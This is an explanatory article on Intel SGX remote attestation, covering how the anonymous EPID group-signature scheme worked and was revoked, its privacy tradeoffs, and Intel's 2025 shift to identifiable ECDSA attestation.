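# Intel's replacement of anonymous EPID attestation with identifiable ECDSA attestation

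## What did Intel retire, and what replaced it?

Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a feature of certain Intel processors, lets a program keep part of its code and data in an enclave, a region of memory that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. A remote party can rely on an enclave only if it can tell a real one from an imitation, so SGX platforms produce signed proofs that particular software is running on genuine hardware in a stated condition. This is called remote attestation.

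For roughly the first decade of SGX, Intel supported signing these proofs with EPID (Enhanced Privacy ID), a scheme that hid which processor had signed. Intel also ran the service that checked the signatures. In December 2018 it introduced an alternative that uses standard elliptic-curve signatures (ECDSA) and gives each platform its own certificate. Intel closed the EPID service on 2 April 2025, and identifiable attestation became the only kind it supports. The case bears on whether anonymous attestation can last once a manufacturer has to maintain it, including on the AI chips for which some researchers now propose attestation.

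### Enclaves, quotes and the parties involved

SGX reached mass-market processors in 2015 with Intel's Skylake design (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022, *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments*). The processor reserves a portion of memory for enclaves when the machine starts. Other programs, the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that divides a cloud server among its customers) cannot read this memory. The processor also encrypts data passing between itself and this memory. The design is meant to let a cloud provider run a customer's enclave without being able to look inside.

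Four parties take part in an attestation. The platform is the machine with the SGX processor. The enclave developer writes the code and records its measurement, a cryptographic hash that changes if anyone alters the code. The verifier decides whether to trust the enclave, and either checks the evidence itself or has someone else check it. (Technical standards often call this party the "relying party" and use "verifier" for whoever checks the evidence. Under EPID these were usually different organisations, because Intel did the checking.) Intel makes the processor and vouches for the keys that platforms sign with.

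Suppose an insurance firm rents a server to run a program over its encrypted customer records. The program needs the decryption key, which the firm does not want the hosting company to have. The firm's developers compile the program, note its measurement and send it to the server, where the processor loads it into an enclave and measures it again. The firm then sends a challenge containing a nonce, a number used only once, so that nobody can reply with a recording of an earlier exchange.

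According to Ménétrey and colleagues, the enclave on the server next prepares its answer, together with a public key that others can use to send it confidential messages. The processor then gives the enclave a report, which contains the measurement, other properties of the enclave and a hash of the answer. A message authentication code protects the report, but only another enclave on the same machine can check that code, so a firm in another city cannot verify the report. Intel therefore supplies a quoting enclave, which checks the code and replaces it with a signature from a private key that no other software on the machine can use. The signed report is called a quote.

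The firm, or a service acting for it, now checks the quote. The signature must come from a genuine SGX platform, the measurement must match the one the developers recorded, and the answer must fit both the challenge and the hash. The firm also checks the state of the platform's trusted computing base (TCB), which is the hardware, microcode and software that must work correctly for the system to be secure. If the firm is satisfied, it encrypts the decryption key under the enclave's public key and sends it. The hosting company can relay that message but cannot open it. If any check fails, the firm does not send the key, and its records stay encrypted.

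A valid quote shows which program is running and where. It does not show that the program is well written, and it does not deliver secrets to the program. Gramine is an open-source tool for running applications in enclaves. Its documentation page *Attestation and Secret Provisioning* treats attestation, the secure channel that is then set up, and the sending of secrets through that channel as separate steps.

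### What a quote reveals about its signer

An anonymous quote shows the verifier that a genuine platform, at some security level, is running a particular program, without revealing which platform it is. EPID achieved this with a group signature, which proves that the signer belongs to a group without showing which member signed. Each processor had its own signing key, but the verifier's side checked the signature against the group. Intel offered two modes, and developers had to pick one when they subscribed to its service. In the first, nobody could tell whether two signatures came from the same processor. In the second, signatures made under an agreed name could be linked, so a service could recognise a returning processor without learning which one it was. Intel recommended the second mode, which is closer to a pseudonym than to full anonymity, as the better protection against compromise.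 Neither mode hid other identifying information in a connection, such as a network address or a login.

With an identifiable quote, the verifier can tell which platform signed. An ECDSA public key corresponds to exactly one private key, and Intel certifies the platform's key in a document called a PCK certificate. A verifier can therefore recognise a platform it has seen before, and two verifiers can compare records to find out whether they have seen the same one. The key identifies a machine, not a person. This distinction matters little for a laptop with one owner, but considerably for a server in a data centre, which may serve many customers and which its operator has already listed in an inventory. Intel was aware that such identifiers are sensitive. Its *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018) describes controls over which enclaves may obtain the PPID, a value that uniquely identifies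 a platform, partly to prevent its abuse "in privacy sensitive environments".

### What revocation is for

Both kinds of attestation depend on the signing key staying inside the hardware. Someone who extracts a key can sign quotes for enclaves that do not exist. The insurance firm would then see a valid signature and send its decryption key to an ordinary program the attacker controls. The remedy is revocation, in which the manufacturer, or whoever else maintains the revocation list, tells verifiers which keys to stop accepting.

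The academic researchers who developed the TEE.fail attack built a bot that produced false attestations with a genuine SGX attestation key. Intel responded by updating its certificate revocation lists (CRLs), the signed lists of certificates that are no longer valid. Because a revocation protects only verifiers that fetch the updated list, Intel also warned that a sample verification tool distributed with the bot would continue to accept the false attestations, since it used a stored copy of the old list.

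TCB recovery is Intel's procedure for restoring trust after it finds a flaw in a whole class of platforms. It differs from revocation in that most owners of the affected machines have done nothing wrong, and keys may not have leaked. Intel issues a patch and updates the information that verifiers use, so that a quote from an unpatched machine is marked as out of date. The quote's signature remains valid, and according to Intel, the verifier decides whether to trust the platform given that status. A patched machine may still be flagged because of its configuration, since two machines with the same updates can differ in security depending on how their owners set them up. Intel used this procedure under EPID and still uses it under ECDSA.

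Anonymity complicates revocation far more than it complicates patching. If a platform has its own certificate, Intel can add that certificate to a revocation list. Under EPID, a verifier can tell only that some member of a group signed a false quote, not which one, so EPID needed its own revocation methods.

### Three separate events

Intel built its verification service, the Intel Attestation Service (IAS), because it had seen few services that let people use an earlier security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, for general attestation. It chose an anonymous scheme to protect users' privacy and charged no fee. By October 2016, Intel was already withdrawing support for quotes from an early version of its software in both the development and production versions of the service (Intel, 2016). Intel told licensees that the production service was for shipping applications and required a signed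 commercial licence, while the development service was for building and testing. A verifier had to contact IAS each time it attested an enclave, according to Gramine's glossary.

Intel (2017) announced that version 1 of the IAS programming interface, which version 2 had replaced, would reach "End of Life" on 10 January 2018. This notice can be mistaken for the end of IAS itself, which ran for another seven years.

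Intel's move from EPID to ECDSA attestation involved three separate events that are often treated as one: Intel introduced ECDSA attestation as an option, dropped EPID from new server chips, and shut down the EPID attestation service.

In December 2018, Intel introduced the new option, Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), in an article last updated on the 9th of that month. DCAP consisted of software components for Linux and a service from which platform owners could retrieve certificates. Large enterprises and service providers had asked to build their own attestation services, and DCAP gave them the parts. Intel said it did not intend to build a service of its own from those parts "at this time". It designed DCAP first for its Xeon E server processors. DCAP required Flexible Launch Control, a feature that lets a platform's owner, instead of Intel, decide which enclaves may start.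 Some machines needed a firmware update to turn the feature on. EPID remained available, and Intel says two later series of the same server line, the Xeon E-2200 and E-2300, support both methods.

Intel then dropped EPID from a different line of server chips, the 3rd-generation Xeon Scalable processors, code-named Ice Lake Server. These support only ECDSA attestation, which left their buyers with no anonymous option, and IAS could not verify their quotes even while it was running. In a support article last reviewed on 28 October 2022, Intel said that all future Xeon Scalable processors would also support only ECDSA, mainly because data-centre customers wanted more control and less reliance on Intel's infrastructure. Intel also confirmed there that all consumer and Xeon E processors with SGX still supported EPID.

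The third event, the closure of IAS, removed that option too. Intel's *End of Life Announcement*, a post on the company's SGX forum, set the date at 2 April 2025 for all active versions of the interface. It is unclear when Intel first told customers. The text of the post is undated, and it says Intel had already restricted the development service on 29 September 2024, "as previously planned and communicated". Its current wording therefore seems to date from between that day and the closure, and Intel must have told customers something earlier. Intel used nearly the same words on its website before the closure, again without the date of a first notice.

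In the last two steps, Intel first restricted the development service, which affected people still building or testing applications against IAS. About six months later, on 2 April 2025, it discontinued all versions of IAS as announced. It had advised users to move to either DCAP or a hosted service, Intel Tiber Trust Authority. Intel noted that many products that had used EPID were past the end of their servicing lifetime, and that more recent ones supported only ECDSA attestation. Once servicing ends, Intel no longer assesses a product for vulnerabilities or issues updates for it, and from the next TCB recovery onwards Intel's attestation information marks the product in a way that rules out a positive result.

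Chips that could sign with EPID kept the same circuitry after the closure, but by 2 April 2025 the service that had checked their quotes was gone. Intel left EPID out of new servers in 2022 and stopped checking quotes from old machines in 2025, so a reason Intel gave for the first decision may not explain the second.

### What Intel supports now

SGX continues, with ECDSA as its only type of remote attestation, according to Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation*. Under EPID, Intel checked every quote, but a company can now use DCAP, which is open source, to check quotes on its own premises, even on networks without internet access. Intel still vouches for the keys, and its Provisioning Certification Service supplies the certificates, revocation lists and TCB information needed to judge a quote. A separate registration service handles the keys that the processors in one server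 share.

Customers can still send their evidence to Intel instead of assessing it themselves, much as they did with IAS, but the SGX platforms concerned now sign with ECDSA. Intel was reluctant in 2018 to run a service for the new method. In 2023 it made the service behind Trust Authority generally available, according to SecurityWeek's *Intel Launches New Attestation Service as Part of Trust Authority Portfolio* (2023).

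Intel has other retirements under way that are not part of the EPID closure. In the Intel forum post *Intel® SGX PCS API versions 2 and 3*, moderator Scott_R_Intel moved the planned end of two old interfaces to the certification service from 30 April to 13 May 2026. Both interfaces are part of the ECDSA system. In release notes for DCAP, Intel also expects to stop updating the Windows versions of its SGX development kit, platform software and attestation components by the end of 2026. The plan does not include the Linux versions that Intel currently supports.

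## How did EPID prove a chip genuine without naming it?

Two Intel engineers, Ernie Brickell and Jiangtao Li, designed EPID to let a device prove to a distant party that a particular manufacturer made it. A serial number wouldn't work because the verifier would need the device in hand to read it. A separate certificate for each device works at a distance but makes the device traceable (Brickell and Li 2009, *Enhanced Privacy ID*). Brickell and Li wanted a proof that wouldn't let the verifier or the manufacturer identify the device, or tell whether two proofs came from the same device. They also didn't want the manufacturer to hold a copy of any device's private key.

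EPID grew out of Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), which Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen developed for the Trusted Platform Module. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that sets the chip's standard, adopted DAA in version 1.2 of its specification. DAA let a chip sign as an anonymous member of a group, but it did not handle stolen keys well. According to *Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2007), if a thief kept a stolen key private, a verifier could block it only by making each chip's signatures linkable, which privacy advocates disliked. EPID added a way to exclude the unknown signer of a suspect signature while keeping other chips' signatures unlinkable.

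The 2007 version used RSA-style arithmetic, with private keys of 670 bytes and signatures of 2,800 bytes. In 2010, Brickell and Li's *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation* moved the scheme to elliptic curves, which cut private keys to 129 bytes and signatures to 257 bytes at a higher level of security. The smaller sizes matter in hardware with little secure storage. SGX uses the elliptic-curve version, according to *Intel SGX Remote Attestation is not sufficient*, Swami's 2017 analysis of Intel's attestation enclaves. Intel also used EPID outside SGX. In *A Cost-Effective Foundation for End-to-End IoT Security*, the company put the number of EPID credentials issued since 2008 at more than 2.5 billion.

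### Setup and join

During setup, the issuer (Intel, for SGX) creates one public key for a whole group of chips. The arithmetic uses points on elliptic curves, where anyone can raise a point B to a power f, but nobody can feasibly recover f from B and B^f. The issuer picks public points g₁, h₁ and h₂ from one set and g₂ from another. It also picks a secret number γ, the issuing key, and publishes w = g₂^γ.

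The public key also specifies a pairing, a function e that takes one point from each set and satisfies e(u^a, v^b) = e(u, v)^(ab). A verifier can use the pairing to check how hidden exponents relate to each other without learning them.

Each chip then joins the group:

1. The chip picks two random numbers, f and y′. It sends the issuer C = h₁^f · h₂^y′, along with a proof that it knows both numbers. The random y′ masks f, so the issuer learns nothing about f from C.
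2. The issuer picks random numbers x and y″ and computes A = (g₁ · C · h₂^y″)^(1/(x+γ)). It sends A, x and y″ to the chip.
3. The chip sets y = y′ + y″ and checks that e(A, w · g₂^x) = e(g₁ · h₁^f · h₂^y, g₂).

The check works because w · g₂^x equals g₂^(γ+x), and the pairing lets the exponent γ+x move to A, where it cancels the issuer's 1/(x+γ). Under the standard "strong Diffie-Hellman" assumption, nobody without γ can make a new A that passes. The values A, x and y are therefore a membership credential on f, and together with f they form the chip's private key. The issuer made A and chose x, but it never saw f.

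### Signing and verifying

A chip cannot simply show its credential, because the issuer could look up which chip had received that A. To sign, the chip instead picks a base B and computes K = B^f. It multiplies A by a random power of h₂ to get a masked value, T = A · h₂^a, which is different every time. The signature contains B, K, T and a proof that the signer knows values A, x, y and f for which both of these hold:

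e(A, w · g₂^x) = e(g₁ · h₁^f · h₂^y, g₂)

K = B^f

The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning it convinces the verifier that the signer has these values and reveals nothing else about them. It shows that the issuer gave the signer a credential on some secret number, and that the signer used that same number to compute K from B. If the proof didn't require the same number in both equations, a chip could attach a K computed from any number, and K would be useless for recognising or excluding a chip.

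To prove that it knows f, the chip picks a fresh random number r and computes R = B^r. It hashes R with the message and the other public values to get a challenge c, then publishes c and s = r + c·f. The verifier computes B^s · K^(−c). If the chip used its real f, the terms containing f cancel and leave B^r, so the verifier can repeat the hash and get c again. A forger would have to fix R before learning c, and could not then find an s that fits. Publishing s does not reveal f, because r is random and the chip uses it only once. The chip does the same for x, the mask a and the combination y + ax. It must also prove that its f did not produce any signature on the issuer's revocation list.

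If the check succeeds, some member of the group signed the message, and nothing in the mathematics narrows it down further.

Brickell and Li define anonymity as a game. The adversary plays the issuer and so holds γ. It can request signatures from any chip and take the private keys of any number of chips. It then names two chips whose keys it has not taken, receives a signature from one, and must guess which one signed. The scheme is anonymous if no feasible adversary does noticeably better than chance. They prove this for EPID under another standard assumption, decisional Diffie-Hellman, and with an idealised hash function. EPID's anonymity was thus meant to hold against Intel as well as outsiders.

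The anonymity depends on nobody else having the chip's f. Anyone who has it can compute B^f for any past signature and check whether the result equals K.

### Random bases and basenames

Whether a verifier can link two signatures depends on how the chip picks B. If it picks a new random B each time, K changes too. For example, working modulo 23 (keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23), a chip whose secret f is 3 turns the base 2 into 2³ = 8. With 3 as its next base, it gets 3³ = 27, which leaves 4. The verifier sees the pairs (2, 8) and (3, 4), and with numbers this small, it could try every exponent and find that 3 fits both. Under the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, nobody can feasibly tell whether one exponent produced both pairs when the numbers are 256 bits long, as they are in EPID.

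The chip can also compute B as a hash of a basename, an agreed value such as the verifier's name. The chip then uses the same base and produces the same K every time it deals with that verifier. In the small example, if the base is always 2, the chip with secret 3 always produces 8 and a chip with secret 5 always produces 9. K becomes a pseudonym that the verifier can recognise. Another verifier's basename gives another base and an unrelated K, so the two verifiers cannot match their records. Brickell and Li included this option in their 2009 account but left it out of their 2010 construction, noting that they could easily add it back.

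Linkable signatures had a practical use. Suppose a server gives each genuine device one key for decrypting films. If signatures are unlinkable, a thief with a single extracted EPID key can return with a new K each time and collect as many film keys as he wants. With a basename, the server can detect that the same device has already received its key. *Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID)*, a set of slides by Brickell and Li, recommends a permanent basename for registering an account with a bank. It suggests that a streaming service could change its basename every day, so that two machines could not share one stolen key on the same day. For a driver's licence with an EPID chip, a random base is often sufficient, and a restaurant could check that a customer is of age without learning that the same licence was there the night before.

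Intel said that an SGX developer who had picked one of these modes at enrolment could not change it later, and warned that linkable quotes might require the user's consent. IAS returned an error if a developer enrolled for one mode submitted a quote of the other. For a linkable quote, IAS sent back B and K in a field that Intel's interface specification calls the EPID pseudonym. If two quotes from the same group had the same pseudonym, the same private key had signed both.

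Swami argues that SGX never offered unlinkable signatures, because the first 128 bits of the basename were always the developer's service ID. That does not follow, because the basename is 256 bits long and the service ID fills only half of it. If the other half changes with each quote, the hash gives a new B and therefore a new K, which would fit Intel's statement that every signature in random mode has a different base. A constant service ID identifies the developer, and many platforms running that developer's enclave would share it. Including the ID would also have kept two developers from agreeing on a common basename to compare their users.

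### No authority could open a signature

David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced group signatures in 1991. In most such schemes, a manager can use a special key to "open" a signature and find out which member made it. This makes members accountable and simplifies revocation, since the manager can open a suspicious signature and revoke the signer's membership. EPID has no such key. In their slides, Brickell and Li call this the main difference between EPID and group signatures.

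Brickell and Li objected to opening because it let the group manager identify the signer of any signature, at any time, without the signer ever learning of it. Under EPID, the verifier has to send the chip the current list of revoked signatures before the chip signs. The chip can therefore detect whether its issuer has put one of its signatures on the list. If none is there, the user can be confident that nobody, including the issuer, is tracing the chip. Brickell and Li admit that revoking the signer of a signature is much harder if nobody can open it, but they accepted that difficulty to give unrevoked chips as much privacy as they could.

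Leaving out the opening key removes one way to identify the signer, but it does not protect a chip if the issuer has obtained its secret f. Whether Intel could have obtained f depends on how it issued the keys.

### How Intel issued keys to SGX platforms

An SGX platform had to identify itself to Intel to get the group key it needed to sign anonymously. *OPERA* (Chen, Zhang and Lai, 2019) describes the exchange. The platform sent Intel's provisioning service its unique PPID and its TCB version. Intel checked the PPID and assigned the platform to a group with others of the same CPU type and TCB version. The platform then ran the join protocol and stored the resulting key in encrypted form for Intel's quoting enclave to use.

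According to Swami, Intel knew that the join request came from a real chip because each processor contains a Root Provisioning Key, of which Intel keeps a copy from manufacture. The platform uses this key to derive its PPID and an ECDSA key, and it signs the join request with the ECDSA key. Each chip therefore used an ordinary, identifiable signature to join the anonymous group.

Swami objects that this "essentially destroys the anonymity of the platform during the EPID join process" and suggests that Intel could have used a join protocol that kept the chip anonymous. But EPID's anonymity guarantee never covered that stage. Brickell and Li wrote in 2007 that under DAA, too, the issuer learns a chip's identity when it issues a key but does not learn the key itself. The anonymity that matters is that of later signatures, which the issuer cannot link to the join process if f stays secret.

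Swami's other, more serious concern is that during the join, the platform also sent Intel an encrypted copy of its EPID private key to hold in escrow. The encryption key came partly from the Root Provisioning Key, which Intel has, and partly from a Root Seal Key, which Intel says it does not retain. Swami could not establish whether the processor generates the Root Seal Key internally or the factory generates it and then deletes it, so he advises users to assume that Intel knows the private keys. He offers no evidence that Intel kept any Root Seal Keys, and argues only that outsiders cannot check. If Intel had kept them, it could have tested every quote it received against every chip's f and identified the signer, as it could with an opening key.

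For some other devices in Intel's EPID programme, the issuer did have the private keys. Intel describes a facility that generates private keys in bulk and supplies them to manufacturers, who fuse one into each device. The facility therefore has each key when it generates it. EPID lets an issuer avoid learning f, but whoever runs the scheme decides whether to use that option.

Group size also limited anonymity. Each quote included the group's number and the processor's security version, so a chip was hidden only among the members of its own group. Chen and colleagues, citing Intel's documentation, say each group had millions of members, while Intel's enrolment advice gives a figure of one million CPUs of the same type. With either number, group membership alone reveals very little about a particular laptop. Because the groups followed the TCB version, a platform that moved to a new TCB level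 would also have joined a new group with a new key, and a pseudonym based on the old key would presumably have stopped matching.

### What Intel, the developer and the owner learned

When a platform attested, its quoting enclave encrypted the quote's signature with an IAS public key, so that only Intel could check it. Intel's specification lists only the signature field as encrypted, and Intel is a better authority on its own format than Chen and colleagues, who describe the whole quote as encrypted. A developer could therefore read the rest of the quote, including the enclave's measurement, but could not tell whether the signature was valid. The developer forwarded the quote to IAS and received a signed report on it.

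Even when decrypted, a signature doesn't identify its signer to anyone who lacks f, so Swami overstates the problem when he argues that sending every signature to Intel destroyed the signers' anonymity. He is more convincing when he says that developers had to trust Intel's verdict. If Intel had declared a bad quote valid, by choice or under compulsion, the developer would have had no independent way to find out, and an impostor could have received secrets meant for the enclave.

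Intel did learn a good deal about the developer through IAS. The service accepted connections only from registered developers, who identified themselves with a certificate, so Intel could tell which developer sent each request. The request also contained the identity of the enclave the platform was running, the identity of whoever had signed the enclave's code, and 64 bytes of data that the enclave had attached, often a hash. The connection could also expose the developer's network address.

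In some designs Intel could also have seen the platform's address. In *Integrating Intel SGX Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (Knauth, Steiner and colleagues, 2018), the machine that runs the enclave contacts IAS itself so that it can include Intel's report in the certificate it shows to visitors.

The table combines the account by Chen and colleagues with Intel's specification.

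| Information | Intel | Enclave developer | Platform owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the chip | PPID when issuing the key, but not from a quote | Not from a quote | Knows its own machine |
| Group number and security version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether two quotes came from one chip | Only if the quotes were linkable | Only if the quotes were linkable, from the pseudonym in Intel's report | Knows which quotes its machine made |
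| Enclave's measurement and signer | Yes, from each quote | Already knew | Yes, because its machine ran the enclave |
| Identity of the developer | Yes, from the certificate and service ID | Already knew | Yes, from the service ID |
| Data attached to the quote | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result of the check | Yes | Yes, in a signed report | Only what the developer passed on |

EPID therefore protected the privacy of the chip's owner much better than that of the company whose software ran on it. This suited Intel's original purpose. Knauth and colleagues at Intel Labs say that early versions of SGX focused on privacy-sensitive client machines, where a service wants to know that SGX is present and the user does not want their attestations linked. EPID suited cloud customers less well, because the machine belonged to a hosting company with little need for anonymity, while Intel could see which enclaves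 the customer was attesting and when.

EPID did not require this arrangement. Anyone with the group's public key can check a signature, and Intel offered a software kit that let service providers build their own verifiers for other EPID devices. Knauth and colleagues write that for SGX, Intel set up an attestation service "instead of publishing the group public keys". Chen and colleagues saw the developer's exposure as a flaw in that service, not in the signature scheme. Their prototype, OPERA, kept EPID signatures but let developers check them without telling Intel which enclave they were attesting.

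## How did EPID revoke a key, and what did that cost?

Nobody could tell which chip had made an EPID signature, so Intel could not revoke a chip by naming it and had to work from whatever evidence it held. EPID has a revocation list for each of three cases. If Intel had a leaked private key, it could reject everything that key signed. If it had only a suspicious signature, it could exclude whichever chip had made it. If a problem affected too many chips to handle separately, it could stop trusting their whole group.

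### The three lists

PrivRL, the private key revocation list, contains the secret value f of each key known to have leaked. Brickell and Li designed it for keys that a thief extracts and publishes widely enough for the list's keeper to find them. Before adding a key, the keeper checks that it satisfies the group's membership equation, so nobody can fill the list with made-up numbers.

The signature revocation list (SigRL) contains the pair (B, K) from each signature whose signer the issuer wants to exclude. According to Intel's *In-Depth Explanation of Revocation*, part of the manual for its EPID software kit, the issuer uses this list when it has grounds to revoke a chip but does not know its private key. For example, someone may connect a signature to behaviour that suggests a compromised chip, or a chip may keep producing an identical signature for the same message. A working chip would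 not repeat a signature this way because it uses fresh random numbers each time.

GroupRL, the group revocation list, identifies whole groups. Adding a group to it shuts out all the group's members, honest or not, so Intel expected to do this rarely. Its manual gives several possible reasons, including a manufacturing defect, a critical vulnerability and a customer's breach of the service agreement. Another reason is a leak of the issuing key γ, because whoever held γ could create new members, each with a new f that appeared on neither of the other lists.

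Brickell and Li's design allows for a separate revocation manager, but Intel generated all three lists itself for SGX and used them at IAS. Only the verifier's side needs GroupRL and PrivRL. Both the verifier's side and the chip need the SigRL, which the chip received from the enclave developer.

A verifier first checks that the signature is valid under the group's public key. It then checks GroupRL, PrivRL and SigRL, in that order. It stops if the issuer has revoked the group, and it skips SigRL if it has matched the signer's key on PrivRL. IAS returned a different status for each kind of revocation, so a developer could tell which kind applied to a platform.

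Verifiers could also keep their own blocklists if chips signed with an agreed basename. Intel suggests this for cases that would not justify asking the issuer to revoke a chip, such as a complaint about a customer. The verifier stores the pseudonym K and rejects later signatures that carry it. SGX developers who had chosen linkable quotes could do this with the pseudonyms that IAS returned. A verifier with a different basename cannot use the list.

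### A worked example modulo 23

The arithmetic here uses only remainders after division by 23, as in the earlier example of linkable signatures. A chip with the secret f = 7 signs with the base B = 2. Since 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13, the signature contains the pair (2, 13).

Suppose someone publishes the secret f = 7 and Intel adds it to PrivRL. The verifier raises the signature's base, 2, to the power 7, gets 13 modulo 23, and rejects the signature because the result matches K. An honest chip with f = 5 passes the same check because its K is 2⁵ modulo 23, which is 9. The chip does no extra work, but the verifier has to repeat the calculation for every value on the list each time a signature uses a new base.

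Listing a key also exposes the chip's old signatures, which Brickell and Li intended as a penalty for the revoked platform. But it also penalizes an owner whose machine someone else broke into, because that owner's honest signatures used the same f.

Now suppose the thief keeps 7 secret, and Intel has only an old signature with B = 4 and K = 8. Intel puts the pair (4, 8) on the SigRL. The honest chip then sends a new signature containing (2, 9). The verifier cannot tell whether the same secret produced both pairs, because EPID's unlinkability is meant to prevent that comparison. The chip therefore has to prove that it did not make the listed signature. It computes 4⁵ = 1,024, which leaves 12, and it can prove this because 12 differs from 8. The chip with f = 7 computes 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves 8, so it cannot produce the proof.

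*Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation* (Jeudy and Sanders, 2026) points out that if the honest chip simply sent the 12, it would send the same number every time it met that entry, and verifiers could use the number to trace it. In the 2007 version of EPID, the chip disguises the values by raising them all to the same random power. With the power 3, the base 4 becomes 18, the listed 8 becomes 6 and the chip's own 12 becomes 3. Because 6 and 3 differ, the verifier knows that the original numbers differed too. Next time the chip might pick the power 2 and send 16, 18 and 6. For the chip with f = 7, the last two numbers always match.

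The chip also proves, in zero knowledge, that it used the same f for the revocation check as in the rest of its signature. Otherwise, the thief could sign with 7 and use 5 for the check.

Real EPID groups are vastly larger. In the 256-bit version, f has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

### Why the chip needed the current list

A chip can prove that it did not make the listed signatures only if it has the list when it signs. In SGX, this added a step to each attestation:

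1. The platform told the developer its group number.
2. The developer requested that group's SigRL from IAS or used a saved copy. If the group had no SigRL, IAS returned an empty response.
3. The developer sent the list to the platform, which signed the quote and included a proof for each entry.
4. The developer forwarded the quote to IAS, which checked whether the platform had used the latest version of the list.

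If Intel had updated the list in the meantime, IAS returned a version mismatch. The developer then had to fetch the new list and ask the platform to attest again. Intel told developers not to trust a quote if the platform kept failing to match the latest version. If developers had accepted outdated versions, a thief could have presented proofs against an old list that did not yet include his signature.

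A verifier can check a stored signature against any later version of PrivRL, as Brickell and Li note, but not against a later SigRL, because the signature contains proofs only for the entries that existed when the chip signed. If a developer stores a quote in January and Intel revokes the chip that signed it in March because of a different signature, the developer cannot tell from the updated SigRL that the January quote came from that chip.

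### What each entry cost

Brickell and Li measure the work in exponentiations, the operation of raising a point to a power. An ordinary signature takes four exponentiations to create, and three plus one pairing to verify. Each PrivRL entry adds one exponentiation for the verifier. Each SigRL entry adds three for the signer and two for the verifier, although combining the proofs can reduce this to two for the signer and one for the verifier.

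Brickell and Li's slides give a signing time of less than 20 milliseconds, plus less than 10 milliseconds for each revoked signature, but do not name the processor. The table applies these figures to lists of three lengths, assuming that proofs are not combined. The list sizes assume 128 bytes per entry, because Intel's specification gives 64 bytes each for B and K.

| Entries | PrivRL: extra exponentiations for the verifier | SigRL: extra exponentiations for the signer | SigRL: extra exponentiations for the verifier | SigRL: signer's extra time, at most | Approximate size of the SigRL |
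|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 0.1 seconds | 1.3 kB |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 10 seconds | 128 kB |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 | 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) | 12.8 MB |

A PrivRL of 1,000 entries is an inconvenience for the operator of the verification service, but a SigRL of the same length could delay every honest chip in the group by several seconds each time it attests. If a million chips each signed once against such a SigRL, they would use at most ten million seconds of processor time, or about 116 days. Newer processors would need less. Brickell and Li say a chip can do almost all of the work before it knows the message, but that helps only if the chip already has the current list. Even on faster hardware, ten times as many entries take ten times as much work.

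The issuer therefore had good reason to keep the SigRL short. Intel's manual says that before adding a signature, the issuer checks whether a key on PrivRL produced it, which would make the new entry unnecessary. The issuer also removes signatures from the SigRL when their private key is discovered. In the example, if the key 7 leaked after Intel had listed (4, 8), Intel could confirm that 4⁷ leaves a remainder of 8, add the key to PrivRL and remove the signature from the SigRL. Every other chip would then have one fewer proof to produce. But the issuer could not remove all duplicates, because without the stolen key it could not tell whether two suspicious signatures with random bases came from the same key.

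If a list still grew too long, Brickell and Li proposed moving the honest members to a new group. Each chip would prove to the issuer that it was on neither list and then receive a new key. Intel's manual lists slow signing as a possible reason to revoke a group and replace it. Smaller groups would also have kept each SigRL shorter, since a chip processes only its own group's list, but each chip would have been anonymous among fewer others.

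Brickell and Li knew their method seemed to require a lot of computation, but they argued that revocation would be rare. Unlike a driver's licence, a chip does not need revoking when its owner loses or sells it, because it is still genuine. It would need revoking only if someone extracted its key, and Brickell and Li expected this to require a physical attack on one device at a time. When they compared their scheme's speed with a similar scheme's, they assumed a revocation list of ten signatures.

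Signatures still grow with the SigRL in more recent designs. Jeudy and Sanders work on versions of EPID that should withstand quantum computers, but these versions need much larger signatures. They estimate that a signature in their scheme would be about 170 kB with ten entries on the SigRL and 5.3 MB with 1,000. For a competing scheme from 2024, they give 11.8 MB and close to 90 seconds of signing time with 1,000 entries. They consider easy revocation the one respect in which private authentication can hardly compete with ordinary authentication.

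### How someone could misuse a SigRL

A SigRL can also help someone trace a chip. Suppose a website wants to know which of today's visitors made yesterday's signature (4, 8). If the website could write its own SigRL, it could list that pair and send the list to every visitor. Only the chip that made the signature would be unable to complete the proof.

To prevent this, Brickell and Li have a revocation authority sign each list, and the chip checks the signature and ignores unauthorised lists. But according to their slides, the owner learns of a listing only if the chip reports it, and a policy built into the chip decides when it does. This weakens the assurance that nobody could trace a chip without its user knowing.

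The slides also propose a way to deliberately trace government identity cards. The agency would record a pseudonym when it issued a card, and could later put that pseudonym on a watch list that the card treated as a revocation list. Whether EPID prevented tracing depended partly on who controlled the lists and what they were willing to put on them.

The original security model assumed that a trusted party managed the SigRL. According to Jeudy and Sanders, this assumption matters because an entry contains only part of a signature. A chip that receives the pair (4, 8) cannot check that it came from a valid signature, so a dishonest manager could insert specially constructed values. In 2021, Sanders and Traoré proposed a stricter security definition in which chips must stay anonymous even if the attacker writes the list.

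Later work found that an attacker could also get an honest chip revoked without forging a complete signature. In the small-number example, an attacker who has seen the honest chip's pair (2, 9) can square both numbers to get (4, 12). The chip never used the base 4, but 4⁵ leaves a remainder of 12, so a SigRL containing this pair would exclude the chip. A careful revocation manager would ask for the full signature and find none. The chip could make this check itself if the list contained full signatures, but Jeudy and Sanders think it would hardly be acceptable to make every signer verify all of them.

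Intel generated the lists for SGX, so developers could not add entries. This protected chips from a malicious developer but not from Intel, which received every quote through IAS and could have listed any signature. Developers could fetch the list for any group, so they could have seen such an entry, but it would have been a pair of very large numbers, and nobody outside Intel could have told why it was there.

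### Stolen keys that leave no trace

Both PrivRL and SigRL depend on somebody noticing a theft. In an example from Brickell and Li, a thief uses a stolen EPID key to obtain a film key from a server and builds the film key into copying software. He never publishes the EPID key, but investigators find the software, extract the film key and look up the signature the server received when it issued the film key. They can then put that signature on the SigRL.

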